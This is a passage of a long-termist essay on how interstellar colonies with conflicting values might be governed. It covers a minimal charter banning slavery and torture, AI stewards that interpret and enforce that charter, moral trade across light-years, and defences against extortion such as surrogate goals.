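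A mind running on a computer could go to A as a signal. The human brain has very roughly 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, and if recording each one took 100 bits, a whole mind would take 10¹⁶ bits. Sending it would take about 320 years at a million bits a second, or about four months at a billion. Either way, the signal would also need 20 years to travel, and A would have to agree to run the mind when it arrived. Transmission also makes a copy, so one person wakes up at A while an identical person is still at B and still wants to escape, unless they agreed to be erased after the transmission.

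These obstacles matter little if nobody asks to leave. Suppose an ordinary colony mistreats 500 people, and each has a 1% chance of asking to leave in any year. The chance that none of them asks in a given year is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so a few years without a request would be good evidence that nobody is suffering. At B, the engineered adults would stay silent whether their lives were good or bad, so their silence is no evidence either way.

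Children cannot use a right to leave. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that a child has a "right to an open future", which adults must hold in trust until the child is old enough to use it. A's people believe something close to this. Feinberg was discussing cases such as *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Around 85% of Amish children join the church as adults. Most may join because they like the life, or because eight years of school did not prepare them for a different one.

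A charter could require B to give every adult a trial year in a habitat run like A. This would help a colony whose people had merely never seen an alternative. But a person designed to love reactors would spend the year missing them. To make the right to leave meaningful at B, the charter would have to restrict how B designs its children, and such a restriction belongs to a floor.

### No slavery, no torture

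The floor in *AI 2040* is very short and rests mainly on its two bans. In a forum exchange about the scenario, a commenter called UmamiCuboid objected that such laws are nowhere near sufficient and not particularly well defined. The scenario's supplement leaves several questions to future AIs, including what exactly counts as a negative experience and whether it matters that an experience is necessary for a very good life. A painful initiation that people later treasure would raise the second question.

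Existing law defines slavery and torture, but the definitions assume human bodies and human lives. The Slavery Convention of 1926 defines slavery as a condition in which someone exercises powers of ownership over a person. B's workers can quit, and nobody buys or sells them, so they are not slaves unless designing a person's desires is a power of ownership. The UN Convention against Torture of 1984 counts an act as torture only if it causes severe pain or suffering, physical or mental. A lineage that had engineered away pain could cut its prisoners apart and repair them without meeting the physical part of that definition. If it had also engineered away fear, it might not meet the mental part either.

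Numerical limits fail just as easily. UN rules on the treatment of prisoners forbid solitary confinement for more than 15 consecutive days, but a jailer could keep a mind that runs at 1,000 times human speed alone for what feels like 40 years and stay within the limit. A steward that went by appearances could also make the opposite error and stop a harmless game. For example, some lineage might redesign its members so that injury alerts them without hurting, and they might take up dangerous sports that would horrify anyone who feels ordinary pain.

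Suppose a digital worker agrees to make a copy that will do a day of tedious work and then be erased. The copy remembers agreeing, but by evening it may want to live. The original's consent covers the copying, but much less obviously the erasure of someone who now objects.

Even the idea of harm may not apply to what B does. Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that some choices determine who comes to exist. If B's engineers alter an embryo that already exists, the child could reasonably say that they took away other lives it could have led. But if they assemble a new genome for each job, a different design would have produced a different person. The reactor worker then cannot complain of losing a better life, because the alternative was never to exist. Most people still feel that such a choice can be wrong, but a floor that only forbids harming people would not prohibit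 it. It would also need a rule about which kinds of people nobody may create.

Indoctrination falls between these cases. A defender of *AI 2040* admitted in the same exchange that a rule against brainwashing is harder to write than one against torture. He was not very worried, because he thought a region's first culture would matter little compared with trillions of years of later change. That depends on the culture being able to change, which Wei Dai doubted. He had raised the problem of believers asking their AIs to keep them faithful, and compared the practice to older ways of enforcing faith, such as the doctrine of hell. The defender expected few people to make such a request, and thought that even those held to one faith would create much that was good over a billion years. UmamiCuboid expected such lock-in to be the normal outcome, especially among fundamentalists, whose communities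 often teach them to avoid any situation where they might question their faith.

Neither side has evidence from people who had such AIs. But the bans on slavery and torture would clearly not prevent the practice, since a believer who asks for help with temptation is neither enslaved nor tortured. A floor might reasonably let adults bind their own minds but forbid them to bind their children's. That rule would apply to B's nurseries. It would also cast doubt on every strict religious school, unless it distinguished a teacher whom pupils may come to disbelieve from a machine that makes disbelief impossible. The distinction works on Earth because teachers often fail to persuade, but a superintelligent teacher might persuade so well that its pupils could not disbelieve it either.

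### By whose standard

A steward that interprets words like "slavery" needs a standard for doing so. If it uses the standard of the founders who wrote the charter, it judges both colonies by the values of people long dead. Founders who believed children should have an open future would side with A, while those who thought parents should decide how their children live would side with B, and might require A to let some of its parents do the same. Past founders have a poor record, and a charter written in 1700 would almost certainly have permitted slavery.

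If the steward judges each lineage by that lineage's own values, it will allow A's choices and B's nurseries, but it will also allow torture in a lineage that approves of it. For B the standard is nearly circular, because the engineers who need approval also produce the people who give it. The steward could instead consult the values of B's first settlers, whom nobody had engineered, or ask what they would have thought after long reflection. Some participants in the *AI 2040* exchange favour a cautious form of this, in which the AI acts only where many simulated futures of a person agree, or just warns people whenever they would certainly wish later that it had. A warning might have changed the minds of B's first settlers, but their descendants would never wish for one.

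The steward could enforce only the rules that every lineage accepts. A and B both reject torture and slavery, as each understands them, so the steward would enforce those bans and let the nurseries continue. But the set of shared rules shrinks as lineages multiply. If each lineage has an independent 1% chance of rejecting a given rule, the chance that all of them accept it is 37% for 100 lineages and 0.004% for 1,000. A single lineage of torturers could veto the ban meant to stop it. The charter could prevent this by fixing the shared rules at departure, but later lineages would then again be bound by the founders' choices.

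Under a bargain, the steward enforces whatever the lineages agree to. A might give up its claim to S if B's engineers leave each child able to enjoy several kinds of work. Both colonies could prefer this to their quarrel. But the children take no part in the negotiation, and the moral objections of a lineage with little to offer would carry little weight. A bargain could also reward cruelty, since a lineage might take up a horrible practice to win concessions for stopping. The floor therefore has to be set before the lineages bargain.

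None of this would be needed if the steward could find out which morality is correct and apply it. One reader of *AI 2040* asked why AIs that can define torture should stop there, since with a little more time they could probably solve the rest of moral philosophy, and people could negotiate about space after that. A co-author replied that people should mostly hand such problems to the AIs, but that making AIs philosophically competent may be very hard. UmamiCuboid also thinks it would be best to hand over to an aligned superintelligence, but grants that this is harder to achieve politically.

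Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, doubts that there is a moral truth. He adds that even if there is one, an intelligent being might find it and not care, just as many brilliant people know how farm animals suffer and still eat meat. A steward would care about the people it serves. But if there is no moral truth, a single morality for everyone has to be somebody's, and A and B would each want to know whose morality it was.

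### Vast suffering and forced uniformity

Tolerating B seems to do fairly little harm because its workers are contented. Toleration looks much worse when the victims are numerous and cannot speak for themselves. Tomasik lists several ways settlers could multiply suffering without intending to. They might spread wild animals to new planets, simulate whole ecosystems for science or for their beauty, or run useful programs that feel pain. He puts the chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70%, leaving happiness out of the count. That figure is a personal judgement, but the scale he describes can be checked with simple arithmetic. A Sun-like star gives out about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, enough to run 2 × 10²⁵ minds at the 20 watts a human brain uses. If one in a billion of them were in agony, one lineage would contain more than two million times as many suffering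 minds as there are people on Earth today.

Nobody would count many of these victims as members of the lineage, so a floor that protects "people" or "humans" might not cover them. They also could not ask to leave. Forethought's proposed ban on astronomical suffering would apply to Tomasik's simulations but not to a lineage that tortured a thousand prisoners. That is a strange place to draw the line for a steward that is already present and able to stop both. The steward has good reason to search harder for larger atrocities, but that does not explain why smaller ones should be legal.

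The argument against intervening is that great harm can follow when one authority decides how everyone may live. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković argues that attempts to impose uniformity caused the greatest evils in history, and cites inquisitions, the Holocaust, and the purges of Stalin and Mao. He also objects to speaking of "granting" settlers the freedom to alter their bodies, because he thinks people either have that right or they don't.

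Ćirković is right about those cases, but his history leaves out others. Slave traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships across the Atlantic for profit, not to make anyone uniform. Owners and their governments long defended the system as their own affair. Ćirković's argument is therefore strong against a steward that enforces one morality in everything, but weak against one that bans torture.

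UmamiCuboid argues against toleration by citing the withdrawal of American forces from Afghanistan, which it says was terrible for the country's women. It was, and anyone who defends toleration should take those women into account. But the Taliban returned to power in 2021 after almost twenty years of foreign intervention, so the case also shows how badly outsiders can fail to make their standards last. A steward would have far more power and could stay more easily, but it would not necessarily understand the people better.

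A simple calculation shows why the floor should treat torture and the nurseries differently. Let p be the probability that a practice does grave wrong, H the harm of wrongly allowing it, and C the harm of wrongly banning it. Banning it does less expected harm when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

p > C/(C + H).

A lineage loses little if torture is banned, even if the victims somehow do not mind it. If H is 99 times C, the steward should act on a 1% suspicion. Ending B's nurseries would destroy the way of life of everyone there, so H and C may be about equal, and the steward should then be more than 50% sure before acting. A's people would say that H is much larger than C, and B's people would say the opposite. The formula doesn't show who is right, but the disagreement is limited, because both colonies would set a low threshold for torture.

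It also leaves out what people learn from variety. If every lineage had to raise children as A does, nobody would find out whether a life of designed contentment can be good. But the burden of finding out falls on B's children, who did not agree to it.

### When the remedy arrives

Suppose that B's engineers design a child in year 0. News reaches A in year 20, and if A's people sent back an order at once, it would arrive in year 40, when the child is a 40-year-old reactor worker. If B has 10,000 births a year, another 400,000 children have been born by then. A force sent by ship at a tenth of light speed would arrive in year 220, seven or eight generations after the child it was meant to help.

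None of the adults the ship found would want rescuing. Changing their desires against their will would repeat the wrong that A objects to, so the order could protect only children whom nobody had yet designed. A steward at B could have begun protecting children in year 0 if the charter covered the nurseries. If it did not, A's people would have two centuries to change their minds, and for most of that time a signal could still reach the ship and turn it back.

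## Whether lineages can trade and keep agreements

Instead of sending a force, A's people could pay B to change how it raises children. Toby Ord calls this a moral trade, a deal made possible by the parties' different moral views. In the main example of *Moral Trade*, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor. Paul agrees to give up meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. He doesn't think animals matter, but he thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth a small change of diet. Victoria roughly doubles what she does for animals at a modest cost, and both think the deal has made the world better.

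A and B could do something similar without shipping anything. B's people think it cruel that some people at A spend decades in work they dislike. B could design children who can enjoy several kinds of work, and in return A could retrain anyone unhappy in their job. Each colony would change something at home that matters more to the other colony than to itself.

A could also offer B stars in exchange for reform. If A's people would give up as many as 30 stars for the reform, and B's people would accept it for 10, then a trade at 20 stars would leave each side better off by the equivalent of 10 stars. A partition without trade would give them neither gain. An imposed ban would give A the full benefit and leave B worse off by the equivalent of 10 stars, so B would have a reason to evade it. If B's people valued their practice at 50 stars, they would refuse the trade, and a ban would take more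 from them than it gave A. The number of stars each side would trade is a poor guide to right and wrong, though, because it leaves out the children and depends on how many stars each lineage had to begin with.

Trade could even help Prude and Lewd, from Sen's example. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promised not to, and both would prefer this to Lewd reading it. But Prude would then rather not read the book, and Lewd would rather read it, so each would have a reason to cheat.

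### When trade gives each side most of what it wants

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, expect the largest gains from trade where groups want different things from the universe. One group may want rocky planets to live on while another wants to preserve beautiful regions. Some may care about the Solar System and others about distant galaxies, or some may want resources soon while others can wait. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, also treats moral disagreement as the source of the gains.

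Two groups can also use the same resources in ways that both value. If one cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both blissful and wise. Suppose each group values stars in proportion to their number. An equal split would give each group half of what it could get from all the stars. If they instead settled every star with people whose lives were 90% as good as possible by both standards, each group would get 90%.

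This might work if B's people care about contentment and A's about choice, since a child could have both. It wouldn't work if B's people value assigning roles for its own sake. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two believers who agree that worship is supremely important but worship different gods. They may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist. Trade achieves least when each group always wants more resources and wants them for one specific use.

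According to the essay, power must also be spread widely enough that people with valuable moral views have something to trade, and majorities must not ban what minorities care about most. The parties need binding contracts and protection from threats. Forethought mostly imagines this bargaining happening before people settle space widely, when they would be trading claims to places nobody had reached. A and B's founders could therefore have negotiated face to face near the Sun, but their descendants would have to keep the agreement while living 20 light-years apart.

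### Promises that a partner cannot check

Ord distinguishes two kinds of trust that moral trade requires. Victoria has to trust that Paul is avoiding meat, and that he wouldn't have given it up anyway, which even Paul may not know. Contract law can't help with the second kind, and Ord thinks that problem is smallest between friends whose deal lasts a year or so. A and B need 40 years to exchange a question and an answer. In that time B might have abandoned its reactors for its own reasons, and A would be giving something up for a change that would have happened without the deal.

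Forethought illustrates the problem of cheating with a trade between Earl, on Earth, and Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to spend some resources on hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl's mind in return. From a distance, a computer running copies of Earl probably looks much like one running hedonium, so Earl might not be able to tell whether Andy had cheated. Even if he found out, the news would be about two million years old, and he would have been making hedonium all that time. Andy's other trading partners might find out even later.

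Whether such a deal can survive without outside enforcement depends on how patient the parties are. Suppose each side's effort costs it c a year and is worth b a year to the other, with b greater than c. Both discount the future at a rate r, so that a benefit t years away counts for e^(−rt) of its present value. A party that keeps faith forever gains

(b − c)/r.

A party that secretly stops pays nothing, and it continues to receive b until its partner finds out and stops too. If that takes L years, the cheat gains

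b(1 − e^(−rL))/r.

Keeping faith is at least as good as cheating when

e^(−rL) ≥ c/b,

or, put another way, when r is at most ln(b/c)/L. The table gives the highest discount rate at which the deal holds.

| Years before the partner stops | c/b = 0.1 | c/b = 0.5 | c/b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (A and B) | 11.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 (across the Galaxy) | 0.002% | 0.0007% | 0.0001% |
| 2.5 million (Earth and Andromeda) | 0.00009% | 0.00003% | 0.000004% |

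Deals are most stable when each side gives up little for something the other values highly, as in the best moral trades. The table covers cases where the partner's effort is valuable wherever it happens, as Earl's hedonium is to Andy. If A instead sends B music or designs by radio, 20 years of transmissions are already on their way when A learns that B has broken the deal. L is then 40 years, and the limit falls to 1.7% when c/b is one half.

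Many people could meet a limit of 3.5%. The Andromeda limit is far harder to meet, partly because r has to include any chance that the deal will end for other reasons. A one in a million chance each year that Andy's descendants would lose interest in hedonium would alone be more than three times the limit in the middle column. Lineages change a great deal in two million years, so the true chance is probably much higher.

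Sufficiently patient parties can cope with the delay itself. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) shows that cooperation can survive any fixed delay if each player eventually sees exactly what the others did. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) extends this kind of result to news that arrives after a random lag or sometimes never arrives. Its players wait before reacting so they don't punish a partner whose report is merely late.

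Patience is much less useful if cheating can stay hidden. Suppose there is a probability p that the partner discovers the cheating after L years, and otherwise it never does. The condition becomes

p e^(−rL) ≥ c/b.

If c/b is one half, the deal fails whenever p is below one half, even if neither side discounts the future. If p is 0.6, the highest workable discount rate between A and B falls from 3.5% to 0.9%. Earl can't tell one computer from another at that distance, so he has little hope of keeping Andy honest.

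Meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation. Friedman and Oprea note in *A Continuous Dilemma* that patient players can just as easily settle into cheating each other forever. A and B would still need some way to begin trusting each other.

### An inspector on the spot

If Earl and Andy asked their nightwatchmen to enforce the deal, as Forethought's design allows, the nightwatchman in Andromeda could inspect Andy's computers and stop a breach on the day it began. L would be almost zero and p almost one, so the condition would only require that c be no greater than b, which is true of any deal both sides would want to sign. The nightwatchman could also check Andy's earlier plans, which would help Earl judge whether Andy was going to run the copies anyway.

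Earl would then have to trust the nightwatchman instead of Andy. This is easier if the nightwatchman is a copy of one Earl already knows and the copies have stayed in agreement. A thick steward would be a worse inspector because its loyalties would be divided.

Local stewards could also make one-off deals possible. If A gave up its claim to S in return for B's reform, A would have nothing left to withhold if B then broke the agreement. Ord suggests that parties to a moral trade put money into escrow and forfeit it if they cheat. A steward at S could likewise hold the system in escrow, releasing a tenth of it to B each time B's steward certified another decade of compliance. The certificates would be 10 years old when they arrived, but B could not take the rest of S in the meantime. A large enough deposit can make up for weak inspection. If only one breach in ten were detected, the deposit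 would have to be worth more than ten times what a cheat could gain.

A drawback of strong enforcement is that it can hold people to promises their ancestors made. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, and cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every law should lapse after 19 years. For A and B, a century would be more practical. If B accepted an offer and began its reform the same day, a 19-year deal would expire a year before A learned that B had accepted.

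An expiry date also removes the incentive to keep a self-enforcing deal. As Friedman and Oprea recount, John Nash pointed out that repeating such an exchange a fixed number of times doesn't help. Neither side has a reason to keep the agreement in the last round, so neither has a reason to in the round before, and so on back to the first. Lineages that want temporary agreements therefore need an enforcer even more than those willing to trade indefinitely.

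### Paying people to stop

Ord considers the danger that paying people to give up a practice will encourage others to take it up, as when someone starts eating meat in the hope that vegetarians will pay him to stop. He doubts that this would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers that they strongly believed were making things worse. This reply is weaker over long distances, because A would not learn for decades which practices its payments had encouraged, and many of those practices might be closer to other lineages than to A.

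A lineage could also threaten harm to get resources from another. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. The people with the best values may suffer most from threats, since they are less likely to make them.

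Threats that are carried out could do enormous damage even if they were rare. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats and the rest on good things. If a unit of resources can do as much harm as good, the future loses only 2% of its value. But if it can do 100 times as much harm as good, the harm outweighs all the good done with the other 99%.

A floor enforced on the spot would remove the worst of these threats. B could not credibly threaten to torture people if a steward at B would stop it, but it could under a partition without such stewards. But B could still use lawful practices for extortion. If the charter permitted the nurseries, B could threaten to raise births there from 10,000 to 100,000 a year unless A gave up S.

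Neyman's proposed ban on extortion would go further than a ban on threatening crimes. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* gives the example of the United States threatening to produce pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a treaty. Drawing such pictures is legal in the United States, so a ban on threatening crimes would not cover this threat. A commenter objects that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, because they use leverage to change what the other side does. Forethought points out that existing laws against blackmail and duress don't rule out every threat of this kind, which suggests that an objective line may be very hard to draw.

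Threats can be hard to distinguish from offers because the distinction depends on a baseline. A threat proposes to make someone worse off than the baseline, and an offer proposes to make them better off. Kiener's *Coercion* illustrates this with a case from Nozick. A slave owner who beats a slave every morning says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because the owner should not be beating anyone.

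Both baselines are hard to apply between A and B. If the steward compares B's announcement with what B would otherwise have done, it has to establish whether B wanted the extra births anyway. It could search B's plans, but a patient lineage could enlarge its nurseries 50 years before naming a price, and by then the larger number would be normal. If the steward uses a moral baseline, it has to decide whether the nurseries are wrong. A's people would then call even a polite request for payment extortion, while B's people would call it ordinary trade.

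A charter also could not simply ban all threats, because some are legitimate. Kiener gives the example of a police officer who tells someone to drop a gun or be shot. Other examples are a nightwatchman warning a colony not to run a forbidden experiment, and B promising to fire back if attacked.

Reliable contracts can make threats worse. B could sign a contract with a third lineage that obliged B to enlarge the nurseries unless A paid, and then tell A that B no longer had a choice. Stewards would have to recognise such contracts and refuse to enforce them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, warns in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that credible commitments can also lock both sides into incompatible demands. The light delay makes this more likely, since A and B could each bind themselves never to give up S and only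 later learn that the other had done the same.

Since some threats will be made anyway, another safeguard is to make them harmless. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, suggests giving an AI an additional, meaningless goal, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If A's steward cared about preventing the sphere as much as it cared about B's children, an extortionist could threaten to make the sphere instead of enlarging the nurseries. A might still lose S, but if the steward refused the demand, the extortionist would make a platinum sphere instead of 90,000 more engineered children a year.

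The extortionist has to believe the steward has the new goal, and B could not easily check this from 20 light-years away. The sphere also has to be about as attractive a target as the children. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds that neither side usually knows exactly how attractive each target is to the other. If platinum became scarce at B, its people might go back to threatening A with the nurseries, and A's steward would learn of the shortage 20 years late.
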